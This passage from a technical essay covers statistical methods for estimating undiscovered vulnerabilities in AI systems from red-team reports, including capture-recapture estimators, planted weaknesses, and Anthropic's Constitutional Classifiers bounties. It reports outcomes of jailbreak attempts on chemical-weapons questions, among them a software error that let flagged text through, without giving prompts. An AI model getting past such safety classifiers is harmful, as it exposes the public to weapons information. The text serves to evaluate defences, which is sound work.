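Ozment tested for such clusters in 155 discoveries over eight years, after merging vulnerabilities that were obviously connected. For each type of vulnerability, Ozment went through the discoveries in order, marked whether each was of that type, and counted the unbroken runs of the same mark. Too few runs would mean that discoveries of that type came in clusters. With a classification designed for this data, six of 16 testable types departed from a random order at the 5% level, when chance would produce about one. With a standard classification, only two of ten did, and one of those was a category for unclassified vulnerabilities.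 Ozment notes that no test can prove independence, since finds might depend on each other in ways that the test doesn't cover.

Ozment then tried to fit seven software reliability models to the vulnerabilities in the original version of the code. None fitted until Ozment merged 32 connected vulnerabilities into 14 discoveries. Two models then fitted, and they predicted about 68 and 52 further discoveries over ten years. But the only model that had fitted an earlier, shorter version of the data was a different one. Ozment concluded that applying such models to this data, as Ozment's own previous work had done, was "theoretically unsound".

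Clusters are less of a problem for estimates based on repeated reports than for models based on dates. The expected values of f1 and f2 are sums over individual vulnerabilities, so they don't change just because similar vulnerabilities turn up together. The confidence interval will be too narrow, though, because nine finds that follow from one idea carry less information than nine separate ones. If the idea reaches every tester at once, they will all report the same new vulnerabilities, and the overlap will be too large.

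### Bounties that pay only the first finder

A bug bounty that pays only the first person to report each vulnerability gives later finders little reason to report it. The missing duplicates make vulnerabilities with two or more finders look as if they had one, which inflates f1.

Suppose that 8 of the 22 vulnerabilities with one report in the 40-vulnerability file had a second finder who didn't report them. With full records, f1 would be 14 instead of 22, f2 19 instead of 11, and the total number of reports 75 instead of 67. λ would rise from 1.14 to 1.42, and the estimated number of undiscovered vulnerabilities would fall from 19 to 13. Chao's minimum would fall much further, from 22 to 14²/(2 × 19), or about 5.

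First-finder rewards may also change where people look. A tester who expects others to have already reported the obvious vulnerabilities has a reason to search somewhere unusual. That would reduce the real overlap between testers' findings as well as the recorded overlap, and keeping full records would not correct for it.

Statisticians have developed one-inflated models for files with too many ones. Chlebicki and Beręsewicz give the example of estimating the number of active criminals from arrests, where a first arrest can prevent a second. The model adds a share ω of extra ones to the truncated Poisson distribution:

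P(K = 1 | K ≥ 1) = ω + (1 − ω) λe^(−λ) / (1 − e^(−λ))

P(K = k | K ≥ 1) = (1 − ω) λ^k e^(−λ) / (k! (1 − e^(−λ))), for k = 2, 3, …

Because ω can account for any surplus of vulnerabilities found exactly once, only those found at least twice determine λ. In the 40-vulnerability file, 11 were found twice, 5 three times and 2 four times, which gives λ ≈ 1.23. A Poisson distribution with that λ would produce about 18.6 vulnerabilities found once, so the model treats the other 3.4 of the 22 observed as extra.

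The analyst then has to assume where the extra single reports came from. If testers would have found these vulnerabilities anyway and the duplicate reports went missing, the estimate is 17 hidden vulnerabilities. If the process that produces extra single reports also applies to vulnerabilities that would otherwise have had no reports, the estimate is 15. Chlebicki and Beręsewicz note that the two versions of the model always fit the data equally well but give different totals. A bounty paid only to the first finder matches the first version better.

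Neither version recovers the figure of 13 that full records give. The model assumes that duplicates go missing regardless of how many finders a vulnerability had, but in this example they went missing only for vulnerabilities with exactly two. It also assumes that the excess of vulnerabilities found only once is not due to unequal difficulty. Hard-to-find vulnerabilities can also produce this excess, and in that case the estimate should go up instead of down.

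*Semiparametric empirical likelihood inference for abundance from one-inflated capture–recapture data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for whether a file has too many counts of one, but explains that nobody can observe which of those counts are extra. With only 40 vulnerabilities, an excess of 3.4 could easily be chance. The ordinary truncated Poisson distribution fitted this file well, and would have done so whether or not eight duplicates were missing.

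### FAR.AI's correction for similar jailbreaks

Timm and colleagues had a related problem when they estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, because ten working jailbreaks might be ten different approaches or slight variations on one. They reasoned that a model with ten different weaknesses is more exposed, so their cost estimate should distinguish the two cases.

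They measure the similarity of two jailbreaks by the techniques in each, ignoring any technique that appears in every candidate. The similarity J is the number of techniques the two share divided by the number that appear in either. Each jailbreak also has a weight w, which is the estimated chance that it would pass both a quick screening test and a longer confirmation test. The effective number of jailbreaks is then

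N_eff = (Σ w_v)² / (Σ_u Σ_v w_u w_v J_uv).

Suppose three jailbreaks all have a weight of 1. The first two share two techniques and each has one more of its own, so J = 2/4 = 0.5. The third has nothing in common with either. The numerator is 3² = 9. The denominator is 3 for the comparisons of each jailbreak with itself, plus 2 × 0.5 for the similar pair, or 4 in all. The effective number is 9/4 = 2.25. If all three had the same techniques, the effective number would be 1.

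Without the similarity term, the effective number in the example would be 3 instead of 2.25. Timm and colleagues multiply the attacker's estimated cost by the ratio of the two, 3/2.25 = 1.33.

This correction doesn't estimate how many vulnerabilities remain hidden. It also assumes that jailbreaks with similar techniques exploit similar weaknesses, which may not be true. Two jailbreaks that share no techniques might both depend on the same gap in a model's safety training, and the formula would count them as two.

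The same formula can estimate how many independent testers a group is equivalent to, with the correlation between testers' finds in place of J. For T equally weighted testers with the same correlation ρ between every pair, that number is T / (1 + (T − 1)ρ). Thirty testers with ρ = 0.1 would be equivalent to fewer than eight independent testers. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes, which corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.44 in this formula.

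### Designing a programme for independence

A developer who wants a usable estimate can have at least two teams search the whole system without seeing each other's reports until all have finished. This costs more, because the developer pays more than once for any vulnerability that more than one team finds. A cheaper option is to divide the topics among teams as usual and also give a random selection of them to a second team. The overlap on those topics indicates what share of vulnerabilities the first search found, provided the topics are typical of the rest.

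Three teams allow a partial check of independence, because each pair gives its own estimate. If two pairs give about 100 and the third gives 57, the teams in the third pair probably have something in common. Agreement among all three estimates is weaker evidence for independence, since the teams could all have learned from the same public collection.

Using different methods makes the search more thorough, but the analyst should not rely only on the overlap between methods. Having at least two testers use each method is safer. The developer can then compare the estimate within each method with the estimate across methods, as with the estimates of 4,600 and 35,000 for PROBE. A large gap would be a reason to report a range. The true total might still fall outside that range, because vulnerabilities that are hard to find by every method lower both estimates.

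The easiest improvement is to keep full records. A bounty program can pay a small sum for duplicates, or at least acknowledge and keep them, and delay publishing finds until the testing period ends. Each report should include its date, the tester's method and model, and any public source or earlier report the tester used. An analyst can then remove copied reports and work out how many testers had a real chance of finding each vulnerability.

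## Testing an estimate against known answers

A direct test of an estimate of undiscovered vulnerabilities needs a case in which someone knows the true total, because a good fit to the reports cannot confirm the estimate. Software engineers have run such tests on inspections, in which several people separately read the same document and list its defects. The inspectors correspond to red-teamers, and the number of inspectors who list a defect corresponds to the number of reports of a vulnerability.

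### Software inspections

The earliest studies had no true defect totals to check their estimates against. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001), Eick and colleagues reported in 1992 on 13 inspections, most of which had found 20 to 50 defects. The next year they asked inspectors whether the estimates for their documents seemed plausible. The inspectors thought so, but they didn't know how many defects had been missed.

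*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, 1995) tested capture-recapture estimates on a text with 38 planted spelling and grammar errors. The estimates were too low. They were closer to 38, but still too low, when the errors found by more than 40% of readers were estimated separately from the rest. A different way of grouping the errors made the estimates too high.

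*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested six estimators on real software documents with known defects. Professionals at a NASA centre read requirements for a cash machine, a parking garage and satellite ground support software. Each of the eight document versions had 15 to 29 known defects and six to eight inspectors. Briand and colleagues applied the estimators to the findings of every possible group of two or more inspectors and compared the results with the known totals.

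The typical estimate was too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no estimator was accurate enough to use, and even the preferred estimator for three inspectors had a median error of more than 27%. The simplest estimator assumes that all defects are equally easy to find and all inspectors equally skilled, which makes it almost the same as the binomial version of the truncated Poisson estimate. Its estimates were still far too low with six inspectors.

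Allowing for differences in how hard defects were to find improved the estimates much more than allowing for differences in inspectors' skill. With four or more inspectors, estimators that allowed for unequal difficulty had median errors of 5% to 16%. This supports the earlier argument that differences between vulnerabilities matter more than differences between testers, although the NASA inspectors may have been unusually similar in skill.

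Those percentages are errors in the total, and the percentage error in the number of hidden defects can be much larger. If inspectors found 20 of 29 defects and the estimated total was 10% too low, the estimate would be about 26. That would leave 6 hidden defects instead of 9, which is a third too low.

Briand and colleagues recommended an estimator called the jackknife. If k inspectors read a document, leaving one of them out loses f1/k defects on average, because f1 defects had only one finder. The jackknife extrapolates from this loss to an unlimited number of inspectors. Its simplest version is

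total ≈ n + f1 × (k − 1)/k.

For the file of 40 vulnerabilities and thirty testers, this version adds 22 × 29/30, or about 21 hidden vulnerabilities, close to Chao's minimum of 22. But it cannot add more than f1. In the mixture of easy and hard vulnerabilities, it would add at most 36, although 104 were hidden.

Chao's estimators usually came closer to the true total than the jackknife, but they sometimes failed badly, with the worst overestimate about four times the true number. With five inspectors, the version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others could not produce an estimate about 5% of the time, because no defect was found by exactly two inspectors.

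In their later paper, Briand and colleagues tried to correct a consistent underestimate by adding a fixed percentage. They found that this had theoretical limitations, which their data confirmed. They also mention a study in which inspectors guessed what share of the defects they had found, with a median error of zero. A developer could easily ask red-teamers the same question, but the median error can be zero even when individual guesses are far too high or too low.

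The tests were easier than a red team's task. The researchers had a list of the defects, so false reports were not a problem, and two people merged duplicate descriptions. The totals used to check the estimates are also uncertain, since they include only defects that someone eventually noticed. If there were others, the estimates were even further below the truth than they appeared.

*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reviewed the field and found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife when defects differ in how hard they are to find, but that experience of using it in practice was still needed. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* (Walia and Carver, 2008) argued that researchers should also test the models on naturally occurring defects before project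 managers rely on them.

### Generated programs for fuzzing

Nobody knows how much of a large program's code a fuzzer could ever reach, so estimates of that amount are hard to check. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* proposes generating 100 programs, averaging 100,000 lines each, for which the answer is known. The researchers would build them using randomly generated grammars, which are sets of rules for a formal language. The rules determine how each program can move from one piece of code to another, so the researchers would know which pieces are reachable. They would include some unreachable code to catch estimators that always return 100%.

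The researchers would then fuzz each program 100 times, for at least 24 hours each, and apply twelve estimators, including Chao's, Zelterman's and the jackknife. They predict that the true value will consistently fall within the 90% confidence intervals. The paper is a study plan published before the experiments, so it has no error figures.

The plan also includes a check for real programs whose true total is unknown. The estimators use the number of time periods in which each piece of code ran, and the length of a period is arbitrary. If 15-minute and 60-minute periods give significantly different estimates for the same campaign, the estimator is unreliable. In 2024, Kuznetsov and colleagues applied a similar check to estimators of how many artificial bugs a set of tests could detect, and the estimators failed it. A red team could compare estimates that treat each tester as a unit with estimates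 that treat each pair of testers as a unit.

Simply comparing f2 with f1 may be more dependable than estimating the total. The paper cites earlier research that found early estimates of the total inaccurate, but found f2 reaching f1 to be a reliable sign that fuzzing could stop. The 40-vulnerability file, with 22 vulnerabilities reported once and 11 reported twice, is well short of that point. If all vulnerabilities were equally easy to find, f2 would equal f1 when λ reached 2, with about 14% still undiscovered. In the mixture of easy and hard vulnerabilities, this would take about twenty times as much testing, so a developer following the rule would correctly continue.

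### Planting known weaknesses

A developer can create a known answer by planting weaknesses in a test copy of a system, perhaps by leaving chosen gaps in a classifier or undoing old patches. Suppose the developer plants 20 and testers find 12 of them, or 60%. If the testers also find 40 real weaknesses, and those are as easy to find as the planted ones, the system has about 40/0.6 = 67 real weaknesses, of which about 27 are still undiscovered.

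Mills proposed this method for software in 1972. It needs no duplicate reports, but planting only 20 weaknesses gives an imprecise estimate. If testers find 12 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of discovery is 36% to 81%, so the total could be from about 49 to 111. If they found 120 of 200, the range for the total would narrow to about 60 to 76.

A difference in difficulty between planted and real weaknesses can cause a larger error. Musa and colleagues objected that planted software defects are much easier to find than natural ones. The same could be true of an AI system if the developer's staff plant kinds of weakness that they and the testers already know about. Old vulnerabilities that a developer restores are also likely to be easy to find, since someone has found them before. If testers had a 60% chance of finding each planted weakness but only a 30% chance of finding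 each real one, the true total would be about 133, with 93 hidden instead of the estimated 27.

Planted weaknesses can also be too hard to find. Every tester might miss a weakness that only one arbitrary phrase triggers, whereas a natural weakness might be triggered by many different prompts. If testers had an 80% chance of finding each real vulnerability, the true total would be 50, and the estimate of 67 would be too high.

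The developer can also use planted weaknesses to test the truncated Poisson model. Suppose testers found 12 of 20 planted weaknesses and reported 6 of them once, 4 twice and 2 three times. The model would estimate that testers had missed about 6, when they had missed 8. That difference is within the standard error of about 4, so the model would pass, but a test this small could detect only a very large error.

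### Predicting the other half's finds

Another check is to divide the testers randomly into two halves, fit the model to one half's reports, and predict how many vulnerabilities the other half found that the first half missed. For the 40-vulnerability file, the fitted values of λ = 1.14 and a total of 59 imply that fifteen of the thirty testers would find about 25 vulnerabilities, and the other fifteen would add about 15. An analyst can repeat the check with many random divisions without further testing.

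A model that fails this check is not a good basis for estimating the total, but a model that passes can still be badly wrong. In the mixture, half of the testers would find about 68 of the 200 vulnerabilities. A truncated Poisson model fitted to their reports would predict 27 new finds from the other half, and the actual number would be about 28. But the model would estimate that the first half missed 44 vulnerabilities, when they actually missed 132.

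Random halves also share blind spots, so a harder test would be to fit the model to one team's finds and predict those of a team that works differently.

### Comparing the estimate with later finds

After release, a developer can compare the estimate with what outsiders find. The comparison should count vulnerabilities and judge whether an attack succeeded by the same rules as the red-teaming, and it should exclude any vulnerability that an update introduced. The developer therefore has to save a copy of the tested version and try each new jailbreak on it.

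Later finds can show that an estimate was too low more easily than that it was too high. The 40-vulnerability file gave an estimate of 19 hidden vulnerabilities, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 34. If outsiders found 50 more in the same version, the estimate would clearly have been too low. If they found only five, the other 14 might not exist or might still be undiscovered. A forecast of how many new vulnerabilities a given amount of effort will uncover is easier to check, provided the developer can measure outsiders' effort.

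### Anthropic's 2025 programme

Developers publish some of the information needed for these checks, but usually not the number of reports per vulnerability. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bug bounty that Anthropic ran through HackerOne. Participants tried to make a Claude model answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 actively participated. It estimated from usage logs that they spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and paid $95,000 in total.

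The participants submitted 113 reports, and the number of successes depends on how success is defined. No report answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of a model without safeguards, so none was a universal jailbreak by that standard. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. No report answered more than five questions in as much detail as the model without safeguards.

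The main text gives the number of successful reports for each question, from 4 for the hardest to over 30 for the easiest. It does not group the 113 reports by technique, so they could describe 113 techniques or a dozen, and it does not state how many people found each technique. An analyst therefore cannot calculate f1 or f2.

An analyst would also have to decide which reports to include. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the grading instead of defeating the classifiers. One apparent universal jailbreak worked because a software error let some text through after a classifier had flagged it. The analyst would count that error only if the estimate covered the whole system rather than the classifiers alone.

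In February 2025 Anthropic opened an updated system to the public for a week. According to Anthropic's announcement of the classifiers, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case. These late successes are a reason not to treat zero finds in thousands of hours as evidence that no jailbreaks exist. They are not a fair test of any prediction from the bounty, because the classifiers and questions had changed. The participants also had an automatic grader to tell them when they were succeeding, which real attackers would lack.

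### The 2026 programme and upper limits

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts against the final version of Anthropic's newer system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that succeeded on more than five of eight questions, and it took 30 hours to find. They found no universal jailbreak that succeeded on all eight. The paper does not report how many people found each vulnerability, and even if it did, one vulnerability would be too few for the truncated Poisson estimate.

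These results do give an upper limit on the rate of discovery. Suppose testers find vulnerabilities at a constant average rate of r per hour, so that the number of finds in T hours follows a Poisson distribution with mean rT. The probability of no finds is e^(−rT). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a result this low would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = ln 20 ≈ 3.

For zero universal jailbreaks in 1,736 hours, the limit is 3/1,736, or about one every 580 hours. For one find, the analyst adds the probabilities of zero and one:

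e^(−rT) (1 + rT) = 0.05, so rT ≈ 4.7.

High-risk vulnerabilities could therefore turn up as often as about once every 370 hours. If universal jailbreaks turned up at their upper limit, 3,700 hours of testing, as in the public test in 2025, would find more than six on average. So the result rules out a system that testers can break universally every few days of work, but it doesn't show that the system would survive a week of public attacks.

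The same calculation works per attempt. The last column here is a 95% upper limit calculated from the paper's counts:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Upper limit per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

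The final version had the lowest observed rate, but its upper limit is higher than the two-stage system's because it received only about a third as many attempts. Even if it were no better than the previous generation, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one find about 12% of the time. The ranking is also uncertain because Anthropic changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions partway through the series.

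All of these limits assume that every hour or attempt is equally productive, which is doubtful if a find requires long work by one person. If each vulnerability takes one person about 30 hours to develop, 17 people working 100 hours each might find several, while 170 people working ten hours each might find none, even though both groups work 1,700 hours in total. The average was about 26 hours per active participant in the 2025 bounty and 11 hours per person in the public test.

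The limits also assume that attackers resemble the testers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a case where they did not. No one in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system in 569,000 attempts, but experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. An upper limit from the bounty would not have applied to those experts.

Finally, as with Systems A and B earlier, a limit on the discovery rate does not limit the number of vulnerabilities. A rate of one discovery every 580 hours could come from one moderately hard universal jailbreak or thousands of extremely hard ones.

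### What a usable record contains

To estimate a hidden total and then test the estimate, an analyst needs more than hours, attempts and the best result. Besides the duplicates, dates, methods and sources already recommended, and a stated system version, success standard and merging rule, a usable record would include:

- a label showing which vulnerability each report describes, with the report's score and the judge's verdict;
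- an anonymous code for each tester;
- the hours and attempts of every tester, including those who found nothing;
- the time each find took;
- a mark for each planted weakness, and a list of the planted weaknesses that nobody found.

Most of this can stay confidential. The developer could publish the rules, the number of testers, the distribution of their hours, and the values of f1, f2, f3 and so on, without describing any jailbreaks. Outside analysts could then calculate the estimates themselves and compare them with the vulnerabilities found later.
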